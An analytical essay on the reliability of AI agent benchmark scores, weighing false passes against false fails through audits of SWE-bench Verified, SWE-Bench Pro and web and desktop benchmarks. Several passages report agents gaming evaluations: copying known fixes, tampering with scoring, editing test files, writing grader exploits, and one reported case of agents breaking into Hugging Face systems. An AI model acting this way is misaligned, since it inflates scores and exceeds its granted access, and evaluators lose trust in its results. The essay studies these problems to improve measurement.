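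### Five paired comparisons

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* comes closer to measuring how much a shortcut adds to a score. It reports five gaps, each calculated by subtracting an "intended" score, obtained without the shortcut, from the score obtained with it. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a gap of 0.5 means 50 percentage points.

| Case | Gap | Source of the intended score |
|---|---|---|
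| WildClawBench: an empty summary received full marks | 1.00 | Rescoring after a check that the submission was valid |
| EdgeBench: a loophole in the evaluation code | 0.859 | Paired scores from the benchmark's builders |
| EdgeBench: repeated feedback revealed hidden targets | 0.835 | Paired scores from the benchmark's builders |
| MLS-Bench: the order of the data revealed cause and effect | 0.621 | Data that did not reveal the answer |
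| Frontier Science: the agent found the source paper | 0.447 | Runs that did not draw on the source |

The MLS-Bench gap is a rise from 0.018 to 0.639, which is 62 points, or a 35-fold increase. The researchers constructed that case themselves, but they found no shortcuts when they reviewed 139 ordinary runs on a version of the same benchmark.

The Frontier Science comparison is the weakest of the five. The paper describes the 0.447 gap as a difference on the same tasks, but 0.447 is also exactly the difference between the average score of runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and the average of the rest (0.403). If agents find sources more readily for easier questions, part of the gap comes from question difficulty rather than the shortcut.

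The researchers don't average the gaps, because they could calculate a gap only where a defensible comparison score existed, and they did not choose the cases to represent any benchmark. They offer the cases as evidence of how severe a shortcut can be, not of how common shortcuts are.

### How often agents use the openings

Someone who builds an exploit chooses the kind of wrong work most likely to pass, so the result is closer to a ceiling on A, the share of wrong runs that the grader passes, than to an estimate of it. Inflation in ordinary runs also depends on how many runs would otherwise fail and how often the agent tries a shortcut in those runs. Suppose 30% of runs would fail and half of all attempted shortcuts work. If the agent tries a shortcut in 2% of the runs that would fail, its score rises by 0.3 percentage points. If it tries one in all of them, its score rises by 15 points.

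In reply to this argument, Wang and colleagues point out that capable agents find such openings without being asked. They cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It got roughly a quarter of its passes by copying fixes from the projects' history. This could have inflated its score by as much as 20 points, though less if the model could have solved some of those tasks itself. METR has also caught models tampering with its scoring. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while searching for material related to their evaluation tasks.

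Given these cases, it would be reckless to assume that agents will never exploit a known flaw in a grader. But the cases don't show how often agents do so, and the frequency seems to vary widely.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* used a language model to review 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. On Frontier Science, the model flagged the score as misleading in 331 of 494 passing runs, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied the answer from it. Those 331 passes account for about 34 points of the 51% pass rate across all 960 runs. The true number of misleading passes may be higher, because the model missed 9 of 38 copied answers in a human-labelled sample. By contrast, five of the audited sets of runs contained no shortcuts.

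BenchJack's most effective exploits mostly interfered with the grading. In the audits with complete coverage, by contrast, only six of 352 misleading runs relied on a fault in the grading process, while 303 relied on a publicly available answer. Looking things up is normal behaviour for an agent. Most of the 352 runs probably come from Frontier Science, so other benchmarks may show a different pattern.

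The same audit reports findings in 24 of 36 tasks from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems, but that total includes openings the agent didn't use. In one task, the agent could have read the expected values from a file, but it wrote a genuine solution. Another task had a fault that could force a score of zero whatever the agent did.

Houlamy and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between what graders allow and what agents do. They built SplitBench, a grader that runs an agent's work in one environment, then stores the expected answers and makes the final decision in another. They converted to this design 180 tasks from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects. Coding agents wrote 429 attacks on the converted tasks. The original graders accepted 230 of them (54%), and SplitBench accepted none.

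Two current agents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol, also attempted the tasks in the ordinary way. The original graders and SplitBench agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons on identical work. Five of the 18 disagreements arose because an original grader counted crashed tests as passes. In 12 others, the agent had changed or added test files. Programmers do this too, so it isn't necessarily cheating, and some of these changes may have lost the agent a pass. Even if all 18 disagreements were false passes, they would add only 1.3 points to the agents' combined score.

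This is good evidence that tampering did little to inflate these two agents' scores, despite the weakness of the graders. It is not evidence about lax tests, because SplitBench keeps the original tests and both graders would accept the same inadequate work. Both would also accept answers that an agent remembers or finds online. When Houlamy and colleagues told an agent to pass SplitBench without solving the tasks, it succeeded 64 times. Of those passes, 47 exploited lax tests, in 34 of the 180 tasks. They did not count how many ordinary passes on those 34 tasks were undeserved.

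To measure the actual inflation in a published score, evaluators would need the transcripts of its runs to count how many used each known loophole. They would also have to close the loophole and rerun those tasks, because an agent that copied a fix, as some did in ordinary runs on SWE-Bench Pro, might have been able to write one. They would need to repeat this check for newer models, which may use loopholes that earlier ones did not. Transcripts help less where the tests are lax, because an agent can pass with faulty work without doing anything suspicious. Someone then has to examine the work itself.

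## Reviews of solutions that passed

Someone who knows a project's code can catch faulty work that its tests miss. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025).

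The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they would in real life. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. METR didn't tell them whether a patch came from a person or an AI. They couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks on such old code, so METR told them the patches had passed an automated grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favours the agents because a real contribution would normally need tests.

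### Adjusting for strict reviewers

Maintainers also sometimes reject good work. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 0.68.

Suppose an agent passes the automated grader on 58 of 100 tasks, and maintainers accept 23 of those 58 patches, a gap of 35 points. Dividing 23 by 0.68 gives about 34, which narrows the gap to 24 points. METR's real averages are close to these, with a gap of 34.9 points (standard error 2.2) before the adjustment and 24.2 points (standard error 2.7) after it. At those rates, the maintainers turned down about 60% of passing patches, or 42% after the adjustment, which METR describes as roughly half.

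The division assumes that maintainers accept a deserving patch 68% of the time and never accept an undeserving one. It is in effect Rogan and Gladen's correction with the false positive rate set to zero. If maintainers accept some undeserving patches, the true gap is larger. If they recognised some of the human patches and judged them more leniently, the 68% is too high and the true gap is smaller.

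The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. The score is still a large overstatement if it is read as the share of tasks on which an agent produces a mergeable patch.

Reviewers commonly disagree in this way. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches. Five developers judged each patch, and all five agreed on only 118 of them.

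### What the maintainers objected to

The table shows how the three standards of correctness set out earlier apply to METR's main reasons for rejection. It also includes a case that the maintainers could not detect.

| Problem with the passing patch | Meets the written instructions? | Shows the intended skill by permitted means? | Usable in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not fix the issue, or has bugs | No: false pass | No: false pass | No: false pass |
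| It breaks other code | No: false pass | No: false pass | No: false pass |
| The code is verbose or ignores the project's conventions | Yes | Yes | No: false pass |
| The agent copied the original fix | Yes | No: false pass | Yes |

The second row involves some interpretation, because issue reports rarely state that a fix must not break anything else. But SWE-bench includes pass-to-pass tests to check that nothing else breaks, so it seems fair to treat this requirement as part of the task.

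The 24-point gap measures false passes by the standard of practical use. It would be smaller by the other two standards, but it wouldn't disappear, because many rejections were for basic functional errors, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The reasons for rejection also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional errors among its passes. Claude Opus 4 had more patches whose only fault was poor code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on that. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models.

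METR's *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025) describes an earlier and much smaller review. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, four of which had passed the tests, and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. Only one of the four passing patches failed to do what the task required, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make such a patch mergeable. The false-pass rate for these four patches is 25% if a patch only has to do what the task required, and 100% if it also has to be mergeable.

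Some newer benchmarks build the maintainers' standard into the grader. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* cites METR's experiments as a reason to do this. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark marks each submission against a weighted list of criteria, and a submission that fails any essential criterion scores zero. This should remove many false passes, but each added criterion could also fail correct work.

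### Whether the gap is growing

METR also asked whether the gap had widened as models improved. The adjusted gap grew by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5), which is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. METR treats this as weak evidence.

The evidence that the gap is growing is even weaker when the results are broken down by model or repository. Among models that were the best available at their release, the gap grew by only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. It grew quickly for Sphinx (21.4 points a year) and pytest (23.7), but for scikit-learn it shrank by 12.1 points a year, with a standard error of 10.0. These standard errors also don't account for the choice of the five models, and a different five could have produced a different trend.

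Even a real increase in the gap wouldn't mean that the grader had become worse at judging passes, because the gap also grows when models pass more tasks. The oldest model passed 30 of the 95 tasks (about 32%) and the newest passed 63 (about 66%). If maintainers had rejected 42% of passes throughout, the gap would have grown from 13 to 28 percentage points in little more than a year, slightly faster than METR's trend.

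*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, analyses only the rates at which maintainers accepted patches. It compares a rising line with a constant by using each to predict every model's rate from the rates of the others. The constant predicted better, with an average squared error of 0.0100 against 0.0129. The post concludes that models' programming ability had not improved for over a year, which is far too strong a claim to base on five data points. Commenters pointed out that the five were a mixture of flagship and mid-range models, and that stronger ones had since appeared. The comparison does show that these data reveal little about any trend.

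### The check on failed patches

In its main analysis, METR assumes there are no false fails, meaning that maintainers would also reject every patch that failed the automated grader. METR considers this reasonable because OpenAI's developers had already screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that reject valid fixes.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed, from 27 tasks. The grader had rejected a valid patch in only one of the 27 tasks (3.7%). The patches came from a pilot and a later check, not from a random sample. Even if they had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 19%.

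This hardly matters for METR's own question. If maintainers would accept 19% of failed patches, they would accept about 8 more patches per 100 tasks, and the unadjusted gap would still be 27 points. The check is much less informative about whether failed patches worked. A patch that fixed the bug with untidy code could fail both an over-strict test and the maintainer's review, and METR would then not count it as a false fail. Maintainers who reject a third of merged human patches will probably also reject some valid patches by agents.

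### Rerunning passing patches against more tests

Researchers in automatic bug repair faced this problem before language models. They call a patch *plausible* if it passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. Running plausible patches against more tests can reveal incorrect ones. This is cheaper than hiring maintainers to review the patches, and it largely avoids disputes about style.

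Wu and colleagues point out that such a retest can't raise a score if the patches stay the same, the tests give consistent results, and a patch must pass all the added tests as well as the original ones. The direction of the change is therefore no evidence about the balance of errors, but its size is evidence if the added tests are fair.

The least controversial tests to add are those the projects already have. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran each project's other tests on all 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They ignored tests of coding conventions and reran the relevant tests 20 times to exclude any that gave inconsistent results. The reference solutions passed the remaining tests, but 68 of the agents' patches (7.8%) failed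 at least one. One of these patches made Django encode session data in a way that the existing decoding function could not handle. The three agents' scores fell by 4.5 points on average.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) traced a different fault to the SWE-bench harness, where the parser that reads test results from a log often mistook a stray message for the name of a test. After repairing the parser, they found 64 patches wrongly marked as passes on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, and 79 on SWE-bench Verified.

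They also had a language model write new tests. If an agent's patch and the reference solution behaved differently under a new test, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been inadequate. One task, from the plotting library Seaborn, requires a curve-fitting function that can handle missing data. The original test only covered missing data in both variables, so a patch passed even though it crashed when only one variable had missing data.

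The repaired parser and the new tests together exposed 176 wrong passes on SWE-bench Lite and 169 on SWE-bench Verified, an average of about 1.3 points per agent on Lite and 0.75 on Verified. Because some agents had nearly equal scores, these small corrections changed the rank of 18 of 44 agents (40.9%) on Lite and 11 of 45 (24.4%) on Verified. The 41% that Caban uses for SWE-bench Verified therefore appears to be the figure for Lite.

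Yu, Zhu and colleagues rescored only patches that had originally passed, so they could not detect patches that had failed only because of the faulty parser. There may have been some, because SWE-bench counts a test that is missing from the results as failed.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a successor to UTBoost, found far more errors. It used GPT-5 to write tests in two stages. The model first wrote tests for code that the fix affected but existing tests did not reach. It then wrote deliberately faulty patches that could pass the existing tests, and wrote tests to catch them. The 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified had 11,041 passing patches, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The average score fell by 14.6 points, and the leading agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

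UTBoost's tests lowered the same 30 agents' scores by only 0.7 points. They caught wrong patches in 10 tasks, whereas SWE-ABS rejected patches in 251. The number of false passes found evidently depends heavily on how hard someone looks for them.

Yu, Cao and colleagues also tested 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where scores fell by 16.5 points on average. They drew the tasks from those that at least one agent had passed, so the fall across the whole benchmark would be smaller.

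### Whether the added tests are fair

Most of these methods treat the reference solution as the standard for correct behaviour, so the tests they add can reject valid solutions that differ from it, as some of the original tests do.

Wang, Pradel and Liu ran into this difficulty when they went beyond the projects' own tests. Their program, PatchDiff, uses a language model to write tests that one patch passes and another fails. It found a difference from the reference solution in 260 of the 877 passing patches. They examined 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, because the instructions did not settle the point on which the two patches differed. In one such case, a user of the plotting library Matplotlib could not save a figure to a file. The agent's patch fixed this but left the figure's canvas attribute empty on reloading. The reference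 solution kept the canvas available, and the issue report required neither behaviour.

Extrapolating from the 22 wrong patches and adding those that only the projects' own tests had caught, the paper estimates that 11.0% of passes were wrong, which would inflate scores by 6.4 points (its abstract gives 6.2). The estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would give an inflation of about 18 points. The estimate also counts a patch as correct if PatchDiff found no difference and the patch passed the project's own tests, although PatchDiff may have missed an error.

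SWE-ABS is more vulnerable to the opposite mistake, rejecting valid patches. The researchers inspected their new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required behaviour specific to the reference solution. They revised or removed these tests before calculating the 14.6-point fall. Without any of the new tests for those 53 tasks, the fall is 11.2 points. The paper describes 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but, as Wu and colleagues note, this is the share of tasks affected, not the share of valid patches rejected. We can't tell from it how many of the 2,184 rejections were mistaken.

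The researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, attributing 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. They had no category for patches whose correctness was unclear, which is surprising because Wang, Pradel and Liu could not decide whether two-thirds of theirs were correct. The paper's leading example is debatable. A Django task asked for a change in how the software passes a database password to another program, and the new test rejects 25 patches that fail when the password is a number instead of text. A careful programmer might well handle that case, but the paper's summary of the issue does not mention it.

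*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) uses a stricter safeguard on SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. Language models from two families judged passing patches without seeing the reference solution or the tests, and the researchers required a counterexample to confirm each false pass. They kept a new test only if it accepted the reference solution and every patch not labelled a false pass. Two of the researchers then checked 15 of the supposed false passes without knowing the verdicts, but one judged 10 incorrect and the other 12. If SWE-ABS were wrong equally often, its 14.6-point fall would shrink to between 10 and 12 points.

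### How many undeserved failures would cancel these errors

If its rejections are sound, each of these studies gives a minimum for the number of false passes, but not for the net bias. The last column of the table shows what share of failed runs would have to be false fails for the two kinds of error to cancel.

| Check on SWE-bench Verified | Share of passes rejected | Points lost | Undeserved failures needed to cancel |
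|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's tests, 30 leading agents | 1.0% | 0.7 | 3% |
| Projects' own tests, three agents | 7.8% | 4.5 | 11% |
| PatchDiff with manual review, three agents | 11.0% (estimate) | 6.4 | 15% |
| SWE-ABS without the 53 tasks, 30 leading agents | 15.2% | 11.2 | 43% |
| SWE-ABS, 30 leading agents | 19.8% | 14.6 | 55% |
| METR's maintainers, adjusted, five models | 42% | 24.2 | 57% |

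If patches are judged by practical use, the errors are very unlikely to cancel out. They would cancel only if more than half of all failed patches were good enough to merge, and METR found a far smaller share in its small check.

If a patch only has to work, whether the errors cancel out depends on which retest is most accurate. If SWE-ABS's tests are mostly fair, false passes almost certainly outnumber undeserved failures among those 30 agents. If the PatchDiff estimate is more accurate, the two would cancel out if only about one in seven failures were undeserved. METR's check can't exclude that rate, and OpenAI's audit of tasks that its models often failed found many tests that required details missing from the instructions.

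## Reviews of tasks and runs that failed

The best-known review of failures on an agent benchmark is OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. Progress on the benchmark had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and it kept 500. It later audited the 138 of those that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the faults they reported. They concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

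| Main fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests demand one particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| The tests check features that the instructions don't mention | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

OpenAI's example of an over-strict test is the Pylint task whose tests import `get_annotation`, a function the task description doesn't mention. The user had asked only for Pylint's diagram tool to read Python's type hints, so that a parameter declared as text would appear as text in the diagram.

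The example of an unstated feature comes from SymPy. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that the function misses the answer zero when a is a multiple of p, as with n = 5, p = 17 and a = 17 × 17. The pull request that fixed this also dealt with two other issues and made the function work when p is not prime. The benchmark gives agents only the report about zero, but the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often fixed the reported bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

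The 59.4% is a share of the tasks reviewed, not of the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the full 500. Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview with two of the OpenAI researchers involved, says in its introduction that more than 60% of the remaining problems are "unsolvable", which is a stronger claim than what OpenAI wrote.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks in a way that favored tasks models had failed. Overly strict tests make models fail, so tasks with such tests were more likely to be chosen, and tasks with lax tests were less likely. The audit was therefore bound to find mostly faults that lower scores. It could reveal little about lax tests, which would be concentrated among the 362 tasks that nobody reviewed. If the reviewers were right, at least 16% of the 500 tasks are faulty, but the faults not yet found may raise scores.

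Olivia Watkins, one of the researchers in the Latent Space interview, offers a good explanation for why OpenAI found so many faults in tasks it had already screened. She believed that the new reviewers could see the models' solutions, and said that faults are much easier to find when reviewers can look at a capable agent's best attempt. The reviewers may also have been more willing to blame a task because they knew that a strong model had failed it.

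### Passing tasks that looked almost impossible

If all 82 tasks were unsolvable, no agent could legitimately score much above 83.6%. SWE-bench's creators had estimated a higher practical ceiling of 87% to 95%, according to Latent Space.

Yet GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those passes added 6.2 points to its score, about as much as the best score had risen in the preceding six months. Some passes may have been good guesses, and the reviewers may have been too pessimistic about other tasks. But the model apparently reproduced the `edit_only` fix from its training data, which may well have included the answers to other tasks.

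GPT-5.2's overall score could still be too low. Suppose the model scores 80%, and all 31 passes are among the 82 faulty tasks. It then passed 369 of the other 418, or 88%. If it did equally well on repaired versions of the 82, it would pass about 72 of them instead of 31, so its current score would be about 8 points too low despite the help from memory. The faulty tasks would raise its score only if it could pass fewer than 31 of the repaired versions. That seems unlikely for GPT-5.2, but it could easily be true of a weaker model with an equally good memory.

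Newer models have scored well above the supposed ceiling. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reports a score of 95.5% for Mythos 5. Even if all the model's failures were on the 82 tasks, it must have passed about 60 of them in an average run. Its score can be at most 4.5 points too low, because the maximum is 100%. It could be too high by much more, and we can't determine from the audit of o3's failures whether it is.

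### Epoch AI's lower estimate

Eight months before OpenAI published its audit, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had called the benchmark's error rate relatively low. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated it at 5% to 10%. They found about 85 tasks that none of the five leading submissions had solved, inspected 40 of them for unclear instructions or over-strict tests, and judged 14 (35%) to be faulty. Applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks implied that 6% of the benchmark was faulty. Including tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

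Part of the difference from OpenAI's 16% comes from the number of tasks considered. If 35% of OpenAI's 138 tasks were faulty, that would be 48 tasks, or just under 10% of the benchmark. The rest comes from OpenAI's higher rate of faults, which chance is unlikely to explain. Epoch AI found 14 faulty tasks out of 40, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 50%, well below OpenAI's 59.4%. If anything, Epoch AI's sample should have had a higher rate of faults, since none of the five best submissions could pass any of its tasks.

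Brand and Denain say they were deliberately strict, to get an upper bound, so a lenient standard does not explain Epoch AI's lower estimate either. For example, they counted a task as faulty because its issue report mentioned a problem with negative hours and its tests also checked negative minutes, though many programmers would consider that fair. More probably, the review with six engineers per task found faults that Epoch AI's smaller review had missed. Epoch AI's current page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, carries the label "Flawed" but still repeats the estimate of 5% to 10%.

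Some failures come from the computing setup rather than the instructions or the tests. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines, for example when a test needs network access. Counting all 16 as failures would lower a perfect model's score by 3.2 points. Leaving them out seems to have a tiny effect in practice. On another leaderboard, it would change GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

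### Loosening the tests

OpenAI and Epoch AI reviewed only tasks that models had trouble with. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) checked all 500 tasks for over-strict tests. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, saw each task's instructions and tests, but not the codebase or the reference solution. A task was flagged only if both models judged that some reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests. In a trial on 206 tasks that earlier evidence had marked as over-strict or fine, this method flagged 89% of the over-strict tasks and 4% of the fine ones. These were clear cases, so the method is probably less accurate on borderline ones.

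The method flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23%). In one, a Django date picker crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The tests require the repaired code to return the exact text "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values, as the date picker already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the tests.

The 30 leading submissions passed 31% of the flagged tasks on average, and 88% of the rest. The flagged tasks may also be harder, so this gap doesn't prove that the tests rejected correct work. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a language model loosen the tests and then regraded old patches. A loosened test had to reject the unrepaired code and accept both the reference solution and the patches that had originally passed. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour, 1,331 (61%) now passed. Counting them all as successes would raise the submissions'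 scores by 6.6 to 12 points.

But loosening a test also allows more bad patches to pass. To measure this, the researchers made the language model loosen the tests for 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. Of the 417 patches that had previously failed, 120 (29%) then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. The researchers read a few patches from each and found that, in four of the five tasks, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one. Aggarwal and Hu therefore describe the gains of 6.6 to 12 points as an upper bound on how much over-strict tests lower scores.

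These numbers allow a rough comparison with the reviews of passing patches. The solve rates imply that the 30 submissions failed about 3,800 times, so the 1,331 patches are about 35% of their failures. If we assume that 29% of the 2,186 patches would have passed any loosened test, whatever their quality, and exclude them, the share falls to about 18%. Undeserved failures would have to make up 15% of all failures to offset PatchDiff's estimate of false passes, and 43% to offset the lower SWE-ABS estimate. Both 18% and 35% lie between those two values. The studies cover different sets of submissions, and SWE-ABS's tests might well reject some of the patches that the loosened tests accepted. Still, the best available evidence about failures on SWE-bench Verified is consistent with a score that either overstates or understates how many patches work.

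### Why METR found only 1 in 27

In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, METR found a wrongly rejected patch in only 1 of 27 tasks (3.7%), far below OpenAI's 59.4%. The two figures describe different things, so both can be right.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model could not solve reliably, while METR used patches left over from a pilot and a later check. The choice of tasks makes a large difference, because Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 leading submissions passed, but only 5% of those that at least 90% passed. METR's maintainers also covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, but this probably matters less, since the rate of flagged tasks varied only from 20% to 31% among the larger projects.

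OpenAI also counted tasks with bad tests, while METR counted tasks in which a particular patch should have passed. A bad test does not understate the score if the agent's patch is wrong anyway.

The reviewers also applied different standards. OpenAI's reviewers asked whether tests would reject work that functions correctly, while METR's maintainers could also reject a working patch for being untidy.

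Some invented but plausible numbers show how much these differences could matter. Suppose about 16 of METR's 27 tasks had bad tests, the same rate as in OpenAI's sample. Suppose also that agents wrote working patches for half of those 16, and that maintainers would merge 40% of those patches, roughly the share of passing patches they accepted. METR should then have found about three wrongly rejected patches, but it would have found one or none about 15% of the time. METR didn't select its tasks for difficulty, so fewer than 16 probably had bad tests, which makes its result even less surprising.

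Correcting a score requires the share of failed runs that deserved to pass, and neither figure measures that. OpenAI's 59.4% is too high because many patches submitted for faulty tasks are wrong. METR's 3.7% is probably too low if a patch only has to work to deserve a pass, and it is based on a single case.

### Failed runs on web and desktop benchmarks

Dong and colleagues sampled 150 public runs that had been marked as failures on five benchmarks for agents that operate websites and desktop software. For each run, they decided whether the agent had really failed, the grader had rejected acceptable work, or the task was broken.

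Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, first judged every run separately, using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers. These were all 74 runs on which the models had disagreed, either about the verdict or about why the agent had failed, and 30 on which they had agreed. If the two groups agreed on a run, their label was final; otherwise a majority vote decided it. For the other 46 runs, the researchers used the models' shared verdict.

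| Benchmark | Failed runs reviewed | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| Total | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Overall, 15.3% of the failures were wrong in one of these two ways (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). WebArena and AssistantBench had the same error rate for different reasons. On WebArena, all five errors were false fails. In one, the grader rejected an agent's correct list of the five posts that recommended a single book. On AssistantBench, which sends agents onto the live web, all five errors came from broken tasks, such as searches blocked by a CAPTCHA.

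WorkArena, which tests office work in the business software ServiceNow, had no errors in 24 runs. Its grader checks particular records and fields, which may leave less room for unexpected but correct solutions. But the samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. The true error rate could be as high as about 14% for WorkArena and anywhere from about 10% to 42% for WebArena. Dong and colleagues warn against reading these rates as calibrated estimates.

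The reviewers also disagreed a good deal. Of the 104 runs that everyone labelled, Claude considered 7.7% wrongly failed, GPT-5.5 and one group of people each considered 13.5%, and the other group 20.2%. These runs were harder to judge than average because they included every run on which the models disagreed. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false fails instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10, so an audit based on text logs alone would have missed many.

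Agents that answer research questions by searching the web have similar problems. For *SearchAuditor* (2026), annotators reviewed 1,674 runs that a language-model grader had marked wrong and set aside 431 of them (26%). In some, the answer was acceptable and differed from the expected one only in format, rounding or the name it used. In others, the question was flawed or the search engine had returned nothing. But the annotators also set aside runs with incomplete recordings, which may have been genuine failures, so 26% is better read as an upper limit on the share of failures that were undeserved than as an estimate of it.

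How many points such a rate takes off a score depends on how often the agent fails. At the 17.5% for OSWorld, an agent that scores 30% loses about 12 points, assuming it would have passed the broken tasks if they had worked. Under the same assumption, an agent that scores 85%, as Anthropic reports for Claude Mythos 5 on the revised version, OSWorld-Verified, loses only 2.6. The rate may not carry over to a stronger agent, though. If the same tasks stay impossible while the agent gets better at everything else, they will make up a growing share of its failures. An agent that scores 85% still can't lose more than 15 points, because it fails only 15% of its runs.

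Reviews of failures therefore prove that benchmarks mark some successful runs as failures. They can't show that scores are too low overall, because a fairly small number of false passes may outweigh the lost credit. For the agent that scores 30% on OSWorld, about 41% of its passes would have to be false to cancel the 12 points it lost, but for the agent that scores 85%, 3% would be enough to cancel its loss. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, and they state that their audit does not measure false passes.

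## Audits that check passes and failures together

A two-sided audit checks passes and failures from the same runs by the same method, so it can estimate the net bias directly. Several groups have looked for both wrong passes and wrong failures on SWE-Bench Pro, but only the startup Datacurve measured both in one set of runs.

### Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In May 2026 Datacurve released a coding benchmark called DeepSWE, with an audit that compared its grading with SWE-Bench Pro's. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten agent configurations attempt each task three times, for about 900 runs per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each patch really solved the problem.

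On SWE-Bench Pro, the judge found 8.5% false passes and 24% false fails. On DeepSWE, it found 0.3% and 1.1%, respectively. In one false fail, as in the Pylint task described earlier, the tests imported a function that existed only in the original fix. In some of the false passes, the agent left a feature as an empty stub, and the tests were too weak to detect it.

The 8.5% and 24% figures must be shares of all runs, because they add up to 32.5% and Datacurve also found that the tests gave the wrong verdict on about 32% of all runs. VentureBeat describes the figures as how often the tests accepted wrong solutions and rejected correct ones, which most readers would take to mean 8.5% of wrong solutions and 24% of correct solutions (A and B in the earlier notation). In that case, the overall error rate would be a weighted average of the two figures and could not be more than 24%. The same is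 true if they were shares of passes and failures.

The net bias depends on which reading is correct. The table shows what each reading would imply if half of the runs passed, roughly the pass rate of models from that period on the benchmark.

| What the 8.5% and 24% are shares of | False passes per 100 runs | False fails per 100 runs | Total errors | Net bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and correct solutions | 3.3 | 14.8 | 18.0 | −11.5 |
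| Passes and failures | 4.3 | 12.0 | 16.3 | −7.8 |
| All runs | 8.5 | 24.0 | 32.5 | −15.5 |

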